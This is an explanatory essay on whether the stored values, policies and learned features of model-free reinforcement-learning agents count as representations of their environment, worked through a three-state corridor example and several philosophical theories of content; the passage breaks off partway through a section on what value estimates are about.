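# Do the internal states of model-free reinforcement-learning agents represent their environment?

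## What a model-free agent contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a board game, a simulated maze or a room with a robot in it. A model-free agent learns directly from the rewards it receives, either by estimating how good situations and actions are or by adjusting its behaviour, and it has no component trained to predict what the environment will do next. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether anything inside such an agent represents its environment. They disagree partly about what representation is and partly about which things inside the agent are in question, because model-free agents differ considerably in what they store.

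### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the agent receives a numerical reward r and the next state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

The word "state" can refer to the state of the environment or of the agent. Murphy's (2024) book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, begins with separate symbols for the environment's state, the observation the agent receives, and the agent's internal state. It then makes the usual simplifying assumption that the observation reveals everything relevant about the environment, and uses the single letter s for all three. This is harmless for calculating values. But representation, if there is any here, is a relation between something inside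 the agent and something outside it, and a single symbol doesn't distinguish the two. "State" without qualification is best reserved for the state of the environment.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later reward usually counting for less. The discounted return from time t is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. A reward k steps away counts for γ^(k−1) times its face value. The sum has a convenient property: the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁.

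A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability π(a|s) of each action. Given a policy, every state has a value, which is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, actions from π]

The value of an action in a state is the return to expect if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards:

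Qπ(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, later actions from π]

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes rewards as primary and values as secondary, since values are predictions of rewards. A state that always yields a low immediate reward can still have a high value if states that yield high rewards regularly follow it. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from experience and keep revising them.

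"Value" can mean two things here. Vπ is a mathematical quantity determined by the environment, the reward, the discount and the policy. The agent stores an estimate of it, a number V(s) that may be far off. When people ask whether an agent represents something, the candidate representation is this stored estimate.

To correct its estimates, the agent can exploit the relation between successive returns. If the estimates were right, V(s) would equal, on average, the next reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. The prediction error measures the gap on a single step:

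δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the agent moves its estimate some fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards closing it: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. This is temporal-difference learning, and the literature often calls δ the TD error. Sutton and Barto introduce it as "a sort of error", and the hedge is apt. The target r + γV(s′) contains another of the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong too, so δ measures a disagreement between an earlier estimate and a slightly better informed later one. It need not equal the distance between the estimate and the truth. The alternative, Monte Carlo learning, waits until the episode (one complete run of the task) is over and uses the return that actually came in.

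### The corridor

Suppose a corridor has three states, 1, 2 and 3, with a goal beyond state 3. The agent starts in state 1 and always moves right. Entering the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step brings 0. The discount is 0.9. The correct value of state 3 is 1, because the reward comes on the next step. The correct value of state 2 is 0.9, because the reward comes one step later, and that of state 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The goal has value 0 because nothing follows it.

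Now let the agent learn these values by temporal differences, with all estimates starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Step | Error, first pass | Estimate after it | Error, second pass | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | V(1) = 0 | 0 | V(1) = 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | V(2) = 0 | 0.45 | V(2) = 0.225 |
| 3 to goal | 1 | V(3) = 0.5 | 0.5 | V(3) = 0.75 |

On the first pass the agent meets nothing unexpected until the last step, where the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 and V(3) rises to 0.5. On the second pass the step from 2 to 3 brings no reward, but it does bring the agent to a state whose estimate is now 0.5, so the error there is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and V(2) rises to 0.225. The last step then gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(3) becomes 0.75. V(1) does not move until the third pass, when it reaches about 0.10. Value thus spreads backwards from the goal, one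 state per pass. With more passes the three estimates approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1. At those numbers every prediction error in the corridor is zero and learning stops. (Where the environment has chance in it, single errors persist even when the estimates are exact, but they average out to zero.)

A Monte Carlo learner with the same learning rate would have updated all three estimates at the end of the first pass, to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. The two methods converge on the same final table, but halfway through training the values depend on the learning rule as well as on the corridor.

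The final values also depend on the discount. With γ = 0 the correct values are 0, 0 and 1, and with γ = 1 they are all 1. In Murphy's similar grid, which has three ordinary states and two actions, only the last move before the goal has any value at γ = 0. At γ = 1 every move has the same value, so the agent has no guidance about which way to go. A discount such as 0.9 favours the shortest path. In a deterministic maze with a single goal, the best achievable value of a state is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026, *Inverting the Bellman Equation*). In the corridor, the exponent is d − 1 because the reward comes on the step into the goal.

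### What different agents store

A table of state values is not enough to act on. An agent in state 2 would have to compare V(1) = 0.81 with V(3) = 1 and then choose the action that leads to 3, but the table doesn't record which action leads to which state. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) makes the general point that an agent with only state values needs a model of the environment to decide on an action, unless a separate policy chooses it.

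Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gets round this by storing a number for each action in each state. Give the corridor agent a second action, "left", which takes it back one state, or leaves it where it is in state 1. The correct table then has six entries: 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for moving right from states 1, 2 and 3, and 0.729, 0.729 and 0.81 for moving left. To act, the agent takes the action with the larger entry, apart from occasional random moves that let it discover alternatives. Its update has the same form as before, except that the best entry for the next state stands in for V(s′):

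Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Because of that maximum, the stored numbers approximate the values of the best possible policy, whatever policy the agent follows while it learns. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping over the edge, and it makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the optimal route, which runs along the edge, so its random moves sometimes take it over. A related algorithm called Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually chooses next, and it learns a longer, safer route. The two algorithms learn different tables even though the grid, the rewards and the rate of random moves are the same.

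A policy-gradient agent has no such table. It stores the adjustable weights of a policy and changes them so that actions that led to high returns become more probable. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays out an episode, adds up the discounted reward that followed each action, and scales the change in that action's probability by the sum. In the corridor these sums are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the agent used only the immediate reward, the update would not reinforce the moves out of states 1 and 2, because their immediate reward is zero. The agent discards the sums after the update. It keeps a high probability of moving right, but none of the numbers it stores has to be close to 0.81.

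Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that policy-gradient agents still need values to learn, though not to act. They call these values "volatile" because the agent computes them for an update and does not carry them from one episode to the next. They find the reverse in agents like Q-learning, which keep values and derive a policy from them each time they act. Whether volatile values count among the agent's contents depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Fox and Loewenstein draw it around the whole algorithm, including its updating procedures, which suits their subject, models of animals and people who go on learning while they act. A researcher who opens the file of a trained policy network, however, finds the weights but not the returns that shaped them.

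Actor-critic agents store both a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. The training procedure uses the critic's prediction error to change the actor. On the second pass through the corridor, for example, the move from 2 to 3 brings no reward but produces an error of 0.45, which is enough to make "right" more probable in state 2. Many versions use the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Current methods still use prediction errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used actor-critic method) often builds its advantage estimates from them, and that deep Q-networks, which replace the Q table with a neural network, train towards a temporal-difference target.

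A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state. It estimates p(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and normally the reward as well. For the corridor, it would hold entries such as "right from 2 leads to 3". It can use these to plan, working out the consequences of actions before taking them. If someone moved the goal to the left-hand end, a model-based agent that had found the new reward once could recompute all its values without taking another step. An agent with only the value table would have to walk the corridor again for the new values to spread through the table.

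| Agent | Keeps between episodes | Uses when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | action values | action values |
| Policy gradient (REINFORCE) | policy | policy |
| Actor-critic | policy and value estimate | policy |
| Model-based | prediction of the next state, usually with values or a policy | the prediction, or values or a policy computed with it |

A model can also be wrong in a way that can be traced to a particular entry. Sutton and Barto describe Dyna-Q, an agent that keeps both action values and a model, and uses the model for extra practice. It learned a route around a barrier in a maze. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters opened a shorter route without disturbing the old one, but the agent never took it. The model's entry for that place no longer matched the maze because it showed no opening, so the more the agent planned, the less likely it was to go there and find one.

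The line between model-free and model-based agents is less sharp than the names suggest. Sutton and Barto describe a program that learns noughts and crosses by estimating its chance of winning from each position. It is given the rules, so it can compute the board that its own move will produce, but it has no model of its opponent, and they class it as model-free only in that respect. It learns to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent, and they say this achieves the effects of planning without an explicit search through future moves. "Model-free" describes what the designers built and what they trained it to do. It doesn't specify what structure the training produces, so experiments are needed to find out whether some of these agents come to plan.

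### Training and use

Every number stored in the corridor agent's table has a label. Most current agents use neural networks instead, because tables become impossible for large problems. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them. A network takes in a description of the state, passes it through layers of simple units, and outputs a value or a set of action probabilities. The activations of these units are a kind of internal variable that the corridor table lacks.

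The outputs are quantities named in the algorithm. An engineer knows where to find V(s) or π(a|s), and an equation fixes what the number is supposed to approximate. The activations of the hidden layers in between are learned features, and no equation gives them a target. Training changes each weight according to how much it affects the output:

w ← w + αδ∇V(s)

where ∇V(s) is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. A feature therefore turns into whatever helps to bring the output closer to its target. It may track the distance to a wall, or a mixture of things for which nobody has a word, and only experiments on the trained network can show which. Recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state forward from one step to the next, are of special interest here. Murphy describes that hidden state as an implicit summary of past observations, useful where the present observation shows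 only part of the environment, as for a robot in a maze. If an agent keeps track of things it cannot currently see, this is a natural place to look.

Prediction errors, sampled returns, advantages, and the gradients that turn them into weight changes exist only in the training procedure. When the agent chooses an action, the prediction error for that action is not yet available, because it depends on the next reward and the next state.

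A trained agent may not contain every component of the algorithm that trained it. Sutton and Barto write that the policy alone is sufficient to determine behaviour. Once training of an actor-critic agent has ended, its engineers can delete the critic and stop calculating prediction errors, and the agent will act exactly as before. If they do, it would be false to claim that the agent acts on its value estimate, because the agent no longer contains that estimate.

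There are exceptions. A Q-learning agent consults its values at every step, even after training. An agent that keeps learning while in use still computes prediction errors. And where the actor and critic share early layers, training the critic has helped form features that the actor still uses, so deleting the critic's output does not remove the critic's influence. Any claim about what a model-free agent represents must therefore specify the variable and whether the claim applies during or after training.

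### Three numbers that fit a corridor

The finished table for the corridor holds 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each value is the discounted reward that the agent will receive. Anyone who knows the discount and the reward can also calculate the number of steps to the goal from each value V, using the formula 1 + ln V / ln 0.9. But the table does not record which states are adjacent. The value 0.81 would be just as exact for a one-step task that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.81, and the same three numbers could appear by coincidence in a shop's price list.

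The fit between the three numbers and the corridor and its reward does not settle whether the numbers represent the corridor, the reward to come, or nothing. It also does not settle whether the entry for state 3, which stood at 0.5 after the first pass, was a mistake about state 3 or merely a number that the next update would change. We need an account of what makes an internal state a representation to answer these questions.

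## What makes an internal state a representation

Philosophers distinguish the stored number 0.9 from what it represents. The number is the vehicle, which is the physical state or structure that has causal effects inside the system. What it represents is called its content. As Egan explains in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, so that there is a condition under which it represents them accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a state has any content from the question of why it has the particular content it does.

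Comparing two agents helps show what each proposed condition requires. After training, the Q-learning agent from the corridor has six entries in its table: 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for moving right from states 1, 2 and 3, and 0.729, 0.729 and 0.81 for moving left. Suppose an engineer calculates the same six numbers by hand and enters them into a second agent that has never been in the corridor. The two agents have identical tables and will make the same moves. If one represents something that the other doesn't, the difference must come from their pasts or from how each would change in future.

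### Carrying information

In the usual loose sense, a state carries information about a fact if the fact causes the state or reliably accompanies it. The learned table meets this condition, because if the reward at the goal had been 2 instead of 1, training would have ended with 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for the moves to the right. The typed-in table also meets it, as long as the engineer looked at the corridor before calculating the values, because she would have typed different numbers for a different corridor. The price list that happens to contain 0.81, 0.9 and 1 does not meet it, because no change to the corridor would change the list.

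A state's content cannot just be the information it carries, however, because that would leave no room for falsehood. Fred Dretske, whose books of the 1980s shaped this debate, called a strict form of carrying information "indication". A state indicates a fact only if the fact obtains and, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. A state therefore cannot indicate something false, though many beliefs represent things that are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief means whatever causes beliefs of that type, then it means "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake.

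The corridor agent's entry of 0.5 for state 3 after one pass raises the same difficulty. A reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5 caused the entry, and it indicates those causes accurately. It is mistaken only if it represents something else, such as the reward still to come. The information an entry carries doesn't determine what it represents either, because an entry carries information about several things at once. The finished entry of 0.9, for example, carries information about the size of the reward, the distance to the goal and the discount that the designer chose.

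### Use by a consumer

Data that no process reads are inert, like books in a library without a catalogue (Egan's comparison), so many theories count a state as a representation only if something in the system uses it. Ruth Millikan built her account of content around this requirement. On her view, a representation stands between a producer, whose job is to make such states under certain conditions, and a consumer, whose job is to do something that depends on them. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why it was selected. In a frog, for example, a nerve state triggers the tongue. The state occurs in response to any small dark moving thing, but catching such things helped the frog's ancestors only when they were food, so on this reasoning the state represents food.

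In the corridor, the producer is the update rule, and the table has two consumers. One is the procedure that chooses the action with the larger entry for the current state, which depends only on the order of the entries. After the first pass, the agent held 0.5 for moving right from state 3 and 0 for moving left, which was enough for it to choose correctly. The other consumer is the update rule, which multiplies the largest entry for the next state by 0.9 to correct the entry for the previous one. This use depends on the size of the entry, and the entry of 0.5 made the figure used to update state 2 too low. If content depends on what the consumer needs, then the same entry was good enough for choosing an action but wrong for learning. A consumer theory must therefore either specify which use determines content or allow one vehicle to have two contents.

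The typed-in table meets this condition as well as the learned one does, because the same procedures read it. A table that no program reads would fail the condition, and so would a critic that engineers left in the file after training but never used.

William Ramsey thinks use of this kind is not enough to make a state a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argued that a theory that calls a state a representation must show that the state does a job recognisably like that of a map or a sentence. Philosophers call this the job description challenge. Egan lists its constraints. The content should be relevant to what the state does in the system. The theory should not count things as representations when they plainly aren't, assume an inner reader who understands the representations, or explain representation away by leaving only what Ramsey calls "mere causal relays".

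His main example of something that may fail is a detector, which responds to a certain condition and passes an effect along. The Watt governor, a device on steam engines, works this way. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms rises and closes the steam valve. Philosophers have argued for years over whether the angle of the arms represents the speed. But an engineer can explain how the governor works, and why it sometimes fails, without mentioning representation, so it is hard to see what the word adds. The dispute extends to living things. Under liberal theories, as Artiga (2024) describes them, the firing of photoreceptors counts as representation, and opponents take this as a sign that the theories are wrong.

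Ramsey also classes the internal states of neural-network models as relays. If he is right, a learned feature that becomes active near a wall and makes "forward" less probable is a relay like the governor's arms, however accurately it tracks the wall. The case for calling the entries of the corridor table representations is stronger, because the agent stores them, discounts them, adds them to rewards and compares them with one another. These operations make sense if the entries are amounts of expected reward, and would look arbitrary otherwise. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, similarly observes that the turning of the cogs in Babbage's difference engine makes sense as multiplication of the numbers they represent. This reasoning supports the claim that the entries represent quantities, but does not yet connect those quantities with the corridor.

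### Sharing structure

Another possible condition comes from maps. A map represents a town partly because the relations among its marks match the relations among the streets. Some philosophers use this idea to draw the distinction that Ramsey asks for, and Artiga notes that they have used structural representations to argue against the liberal view of detectors. Ramsey's example is a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a rudder runs along a groove of the same shape inside the car. He counts the groove as a representation of the tunnel. Others doubt this. The groove is useless on any other track, and François Tonneau objected that by the same standard a key represents a lock.

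The corridor table shares structure with the corridor. Its three entries for moving right increase toward the goal, and neighbouring entries differ by a factor of 0.9. The typed-in table and the price list have the same structure. This illustrates a general problem that Egan raises for theories based on similarity: a set of internal states is likely to resemble any number of things in the world. Resemblance is also symmetric, so the corridor resembles the table, but it doesn't represent the table. Theories based on similarity have to add that the system uses the correspondence.

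This agent uses only part of the correspondence when it acts. In state 2 it compares 0.9 with 0.729, its entries for moving right and left from that state. It never compares its entry for state 1 with its entry for state 3 when it acts, so the order that mirrors the layout of the corridor does not affect its choice. The update rule does relate one state's entries to the next state's, but only for a transition that has just occurred. In acting, the agent uses only the match between the order of two numbers and the order of two returns, which is at most a map of its options.

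### Functions from selection and training

Theories that appeal to functions separate the two tables, which the conditions so far do not. Many philosophers think these theories also allow for misrepresentation, which the earlier conditions left out, because something can have a function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because natural selection favoured pineal glands for doing so. This is the etiological view of functions, on which a thing's history determines its function. Theories on which content depends on functions are called teleosemantic, and most of them adopt the etiological view.

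Learning can stand in for natural selection here. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares the two: selection spreads traits whose effects lead to offspring, and training preserves combinations of network weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. In both cases, we can explain why a feature is present by citing what features of that type did. Persisting because of its effects isn't quite sufficient for something to have a function. Gas from a leaking hose may poison whoever comes to mend it, so the leak persists, but nobody thinks poisoning people is the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea in replying that selection and learning from feedback also both build complex systems that reliably reach certain outcomes.

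Dretske's mature theory is based on functions of this sort. A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and reinforcement connects that state to pecking because the state was correlated with red pellets. From then on, according to Dretske, the state has the function of indicating red pellets and therefore represents them.

In the corridor, the state that acquires content is whatever signal registers that the agent is in state 2, which the agent uses to find the correct row of its table, rather than the value 0.9. Learning connects that signal to moving right, and the values are part of the connection. Dretske's account thus bears more directly on a network's learned features than on its value estimates. In the second agent, the engineer typed in the connection, so learning did not recruit the signal, and the signal has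 no content of this kind. Butlin reports that Dretske went further and called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the grounds that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This is odd, given that Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks.

In Shea's own theory, varitel semantics, a function can be established by natural selection, by contribution to an organism's own persistence, or by learning with feedback. The system must also produce the outcome under varying conditions. An internal state then gets its content from a correlation or structural correspondence that explains how the system performs that function. The trained corridor agent is a small but fair candidate. It reaches the goal from any of the three states, it learned to do so from reward feedback, and the correlation between its entries and the returns explains how it succeeds.

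Butlin's main concern is a difference between two kinds of training. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct output. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Butlin argues that it satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency. Patterns in the network correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected them to the output "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, and its training would not have been sensitive to such an effect even if there had been one.

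A reinforcement learner never learns what the correct output was. It gets a reward and a new input, and its own output helps to determine both. To do well it has to produce some outputs for the sake of what they make possible later, as the corridor agent does when it moves from state 1 to state 2 for no reward. Butlin concludes that both kinds of training give functions to parts of a system, but that only reinforcement learning, of the two, gives the whole system goals. These are standards of success defined by the effects of its outputs over an episode. (In Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, he argues that such systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency.)

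This argument depends on the agent's history. Butlin holds that an agent keeps its status after its engineers have stopped all learning, because past learning still explains its outputs. He denies that status to a network trained by supervised learning to copy the same behaviour, and to a robot programmed to take an efficient route through a particular maze, a case close to the typed-in corridor agent.

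None of this is an argument that internal states have content. Butlin says that his paper is not about representation, and a policy-gradient agent shows why having goals needs to be distinguished from representing. It too learns to produce outputs for their later effects, so it should have goals by his standard, but it may have only a disposition to move right. Within an actor-critic agent, the two kinds of training are also closer than the contrast suggests. Training strengthens the actor's dispositions when they lead to more reward than expected. It adjusts the critic's estimate to match a target, much as AlexNet's training does with its outputs, except that the critic's target includes another estimate. The critic succeeds when it gives a bad state an accurate low value. If training determines functions, then the function of a value estimate is to match returns, and the function of the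 actor is to produce them.

The typed-in table does have content, which the engineer gave it, as she did her pencilled notes. Philosophers call such content derived, and a theory of where content ultimately comes from would be circular if it relied on it. The learned table has a claim to underived content that the typed-in one lacks in this respect: no designer chose 0.9 for the move from state 2. That value came from the corridor's feedback, through an update rule that would have produced other numbers in a different environment. People did design the rule and choose the reward, which gives some force to the suspicion that the learned table's content is also derived. Butlin accepts that every actual form of learning owes its existence to natural selection or design, and he takes this as a further reason to credit its products with functions.

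The difference between the two agents may also shrink over time. Suppose the engineer puts the second agent in the corridor and leaves learning switched on. Every prediction error is zero, so learning changes nothing, but it would have changed any wrong entry. Some etiological theories tie functions to recent selection, including selection that maintains a trait. On such a theory, the numbers the engineer typed in could acquire the function of matching returns without changing.

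### Room for error

Many philosophers think that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent, and this condition is the hardest to establish without begging the question. Buckner quotes Dretske's warning that, unless a system has a determinate function, one can always explain away its errors by changing what it is supposed to indicate. For example, one could treat the half-trained entry of 0.5 as an accurate running average of the targets so far, with an initial zero included, rather than as a mistake.

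Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's theory cannot provide both determinate content and realistic error. If indication requires perfect correlation during learning, a state represents whatever it correlated with perfectly, and it can misrepresent only after learning, in a different environment. But animals make mistakes throughout training, and learning often never ends. If weaker correlations are enough, errors are possible from the start, but there are too many candidates for what the state represents. A state that guides a bird's feeding might correlate to various degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks.

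In a small artificial environment, even the strict version loses its advantage. The signal for state 2 correlates perfectly with being in state 2, with being two steps from the reward, and with being somewhere that moving right yields 0.9. Because these properties always occur together, perfect correlation cannot determine which of them the signal represents.

On Buckner's forward-looking alternative, a state's content is whatever the system's error correction reliably tends to bring the state into better informational contact with over time. An early attempt can then be wrong about what the system is still learning to track. The 0.5 naturally counts as an underestimate of the return from state 3, because further passes would have moved it towards the true value of 1.

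It also gives a different result for the typed-in table. Suppose the engineer mistypes the entry for moving right from state 1 as 0.18 instead of 0.81. Because this is lower than the 0.729 for moving left, the agent goes left and bumps into the end wall. With no random moves and a learning rate of 0.5, it would do this 28 times, since each bump lowers the entry for moving left by only a twentieth. Then it would try moving right, which would raise the entry for that move to 0.495 and afterwards towards 0.81. If representation depends only on past learning, the engineer has made a mistake but the agent has misrepresented nothing, whereas a forward-looking theory allows that the agent underrated the move.

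Miłkowski argues in *Representationalism and Rationality* that misrepresentation is necessary for learning from mistakes and for explaining certain failures of action. Cases like this one give that view some support. The fact that 0.18 is less than 0.729 accounts for every step the agent takes, but it doesn't explain why going left was a failure or why the entries later changed in the direction they did. An opponent could still reply that the true returns and the update rule explain both without treating the entry as a claim about anything.

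Buckner assigns contents to whole agents whose learning is richer than simple conditioning, and he did not design his theory for tables of values. He leaves the kind of conditioning Dretske discusses to a lower tier of content. He also grounds content in the agent's ability to detect its own misrepresentations, and temporal-difference errors are at best a rough way to detect them. On the first pass through the corridor, for example, the errors at states 1 and 2 were zero although both estimates were wrong. The errors are reliable only in their long-run tendency. An agent that has stopped learning has no such tendency, so a strict application of the theory would leave a frozen network with no forward-looking content, however good its estimates.

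### Content as an explanatory gloss

Egan thinks that the search for a natural relation that fixes content has failed and that cognitive science doesn't need one. In her example of an adding machine, one mapping groups the machine's physical states into numerals, which are the vehicles, and a second assigns numbers to the numerals as their contents. Being in the states assigned to 2 and 3 causes the machine to enter the state assigned to 5. The first mapping describes real causal structure, while the second is an interpretation. For everyday contents like "fly" or "edge", she calls this interpretation an "intentional gloss", which theorists add to connect the mechanism with the ability they set out to explain.

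A theorist's choice of gloss depends partly on their purposes. Someone who studies the frog's place in its habitat will say that its nerve state represents a fly. Someone who studies how the frog's visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". But the states have to track whatever the gloss says they represent. For example, a system's states can be interpreted as representing stock prices only if they are causally connected to the market. Misrepresentation is still possible, because once a theorist has settled on "fly", the state is in error when it occurs without a fly.

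Egan's view fits reinforcement learning rather well. What she would call the theory proper consists of the equations, the stored numbers, and the facts about how those numbers vary with conditions outside the agent. It includes a purely mathematical content, which is the function the mechanism computes. For a value estimate, that function is an expected discounted sum of rewards. "How good it is to be near the goal" and "two steps from the goal" are both glosses on this content. Both glosses apply to both tables, because what needs explaining is how each agent works now, but neither applies to the price list.

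A drawback of Egan's view is that content does no causal explaining. Ramsey requires content to be relevant to what a state does, but Egan thinks this is backwards, since theorists choose contents to display the causal role the state already has. She also accepts that a finished explanation may contain only what look like causal relays. She argues that successful reductions look like this, as when biochemistry explained life without a vital force. This is a reasonable defence of scientists' practice, but it leaves open whether the agent represents its corridor regardless of who is explaining it.

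### Whether action needs content at all

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, draw a harsher conclusion from the same failure. Their "hard problem of content" is that covariation between two things is not content, and that adding a biological function of responding to the covariation doesn't make it content. They prefer to explain perception and action without content. On their view, someone who chases and catches a swirling leaf directs her movements at the leaf without representing it.

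Radical enactivists do allow content in thought that involves language. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical blog post, replies that their argument "proves too much": if natural facts cannot yield content, they cannot yield it for speakers either. The post also complains that they overlook the progress made since teleosemantics appeared. The first objection shows that enactivists still have to explain how speakers' thoughts get content, but not that a value table has content.

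Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to answer Hutto and Myin in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021), and *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021) makes the case more briefly. They criticise Hutto and Myin for considering only one sort of representation, a percept-like state that a stimulus triggers and that indicates how the world is. They trace this picture to 1950s research on the frog's "fly detectors". A value estimate, by contrast, stands in for the total reward that an agent can expect, which is not an object in front of the agent and does not trigger the estimate. Reward also isn't a property that things have independently of the animal, since sugar rewards a hungry monkey but not a cat. The purpose of such states is to find opportunities for successful action.

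Philosophers draw a related distinction between descriptive content, which is about how things are, and directive content, which is about what to do. A state that isn't percept-like might still have either kind of content, or it might have neither. Rusanen and colleagues write that success in reinforcement learning means maximising reward, not representing the world accurately. That is true of the policy, but a value estimate of 0.5 is inaccurate in an ordinary sense when the return is 1, even though the agent may act well on it.

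Two features of their reply limit its use for model-free agents. First, half of it concerns forward models, which predict the next state, and their agent chooses actions by multiplying values by the predicted probabilities of next states. Without the model, only the value estimates are left. Second, they use "environment" for the state space specified in the algorithm, which may or may not correspond to a physical place, so they defend content about expected reward, not about corridors or leaves. They concede that no suitable philosophical account exists of how such abstract states get their content. Hutto and Myin could therefore accept this description of the algorithm and ask the original question again. The reply is more successful against the assumption that a state must resemble a percept to represent.

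### Where the accounts agree and part

Applying the accounts to the two corridor agents, with learning switched off in both, gives roughly these results. Dretske's row concerns the signal for a state, and the other rows concern the table's entries.

| Account | What settles the content | Trained agent | Typed-in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | what learning recruited the state to indicate | has content | none of its own |
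| Millikan | what the consumer's success depends on, given its history | has content | at most derived from the engineer |
| Shea | the relation that explains success at a learned or selected task | has content | none from learning |
| Buckner (extended to values) | what error correction is moving the state towards | none once learning stops | none unless learning starts |
| Egan | what serves the explanation, within what the state tracks | whatever the gloss assigns | the same |

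All five accounts require a vehicle that plays a causal part in what the system does and whose content can be wrong. Correlation alone is not enough for any of them. Ramsey would accept these requirements and add that the vehicle must do something a relay could not. Hutto and Myin would reply that meeting these requirements still doesn't produce content.

The disagreement over history affects research on trained networks. On the accounts of Dretske, Millikan and Shea, two networks with identical weights can differ in content if only one of them learned its weights. A researcher who has only the weights can find out what the network's states correlate with and how the network uses them, but on these accounts would also need to know how it was trained to say what the states represent. Egan would let the researcher say what they represent without knowing this, provided the aim was to explain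 how the network works now.

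## What a value estimate is about

If a learned value estimate has content, we still have to say what that content is. Suppose an agent is at a fork in a passage, where moving left ends the episode with a reward of 1 and moving right ends it with no reward. The agent stores a number for the fork, V(fork), and perhaps one for each move, Q(fork, left) and Q(fork, right). These numbers could be about at least four different things, and what they are about determines when they are wrong.

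| Candidate content | What would make the estimate wrong |
|---|---|
| the discounted reward to expect under the current policy | the agent, behaving as it now does, would receive a different amount on average |
| how good the state or action is | its goodness, however one defines it, differs from the number |
| the environmental feature that reward has tracked | the feature is absent |
| an instruction to approach the state or choose the action | nothing would make it false, though the agent might fail to carry it out |

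The textbook definition of value supports the first candidate. The theories of content and ordinary speech about what an agent "likes" or "wants" support the others, so the candidates need testing on cases where they differ.

### One fork, two correct values

An agent that turns left or right at random receives a reward of 1 half the time, so the correct value of the fork under its policy is 0.5. Under the best policy, which always goes left, the correct value is 1. The value differs even though the passage is the same, so if the estimate represents the reward expected under the current policy, it is partly about the agent's own behaviour.

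Suppose a critic has learned the correct value of 0.5 at the fork while the actor moved at random. If the engineers then install an actor that always goes left, the estimate immediately becomes wrong, although neither the stored number nor the fork has changed.

We can avoid this by taking "how good the state is" to mean the best return available from it. The correct value is then 1 throughout, and 0.5 was an underestimate even while the agent wandered. Which description fits an agent better depends on its learning rule. Suppose the agent makes a random move one time in ten. It then goes left 95% of the time, because half of its random moves go left anyway. Consider its estimate for stepping forward from the place just before the fork, with a discount of 0.9. Sarsa, which learns the values of the policy it follows, ends up near 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while Q-learning approaches 0.9. The two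 agents behave identically and their estimates differ, but neither has made a mistake, because training corrects them towards different quantities. (At the fork itself both learn 1 for left and 0 for right. No choices remain after either move, so the later policy can't affect these values.)

*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) makes this dependence explicit. It discusses general value functions, which predict the discounted sum of any signal the agent receives, such as reward. The signal, the discount and the policy are "question parameters", which determine what the prediction is about. The learning rate and similar settings are "answer parameters", which affect only how the agent learns it. The estimates of 0.5 and 1 for the fork are therefore correct answers to different questions.

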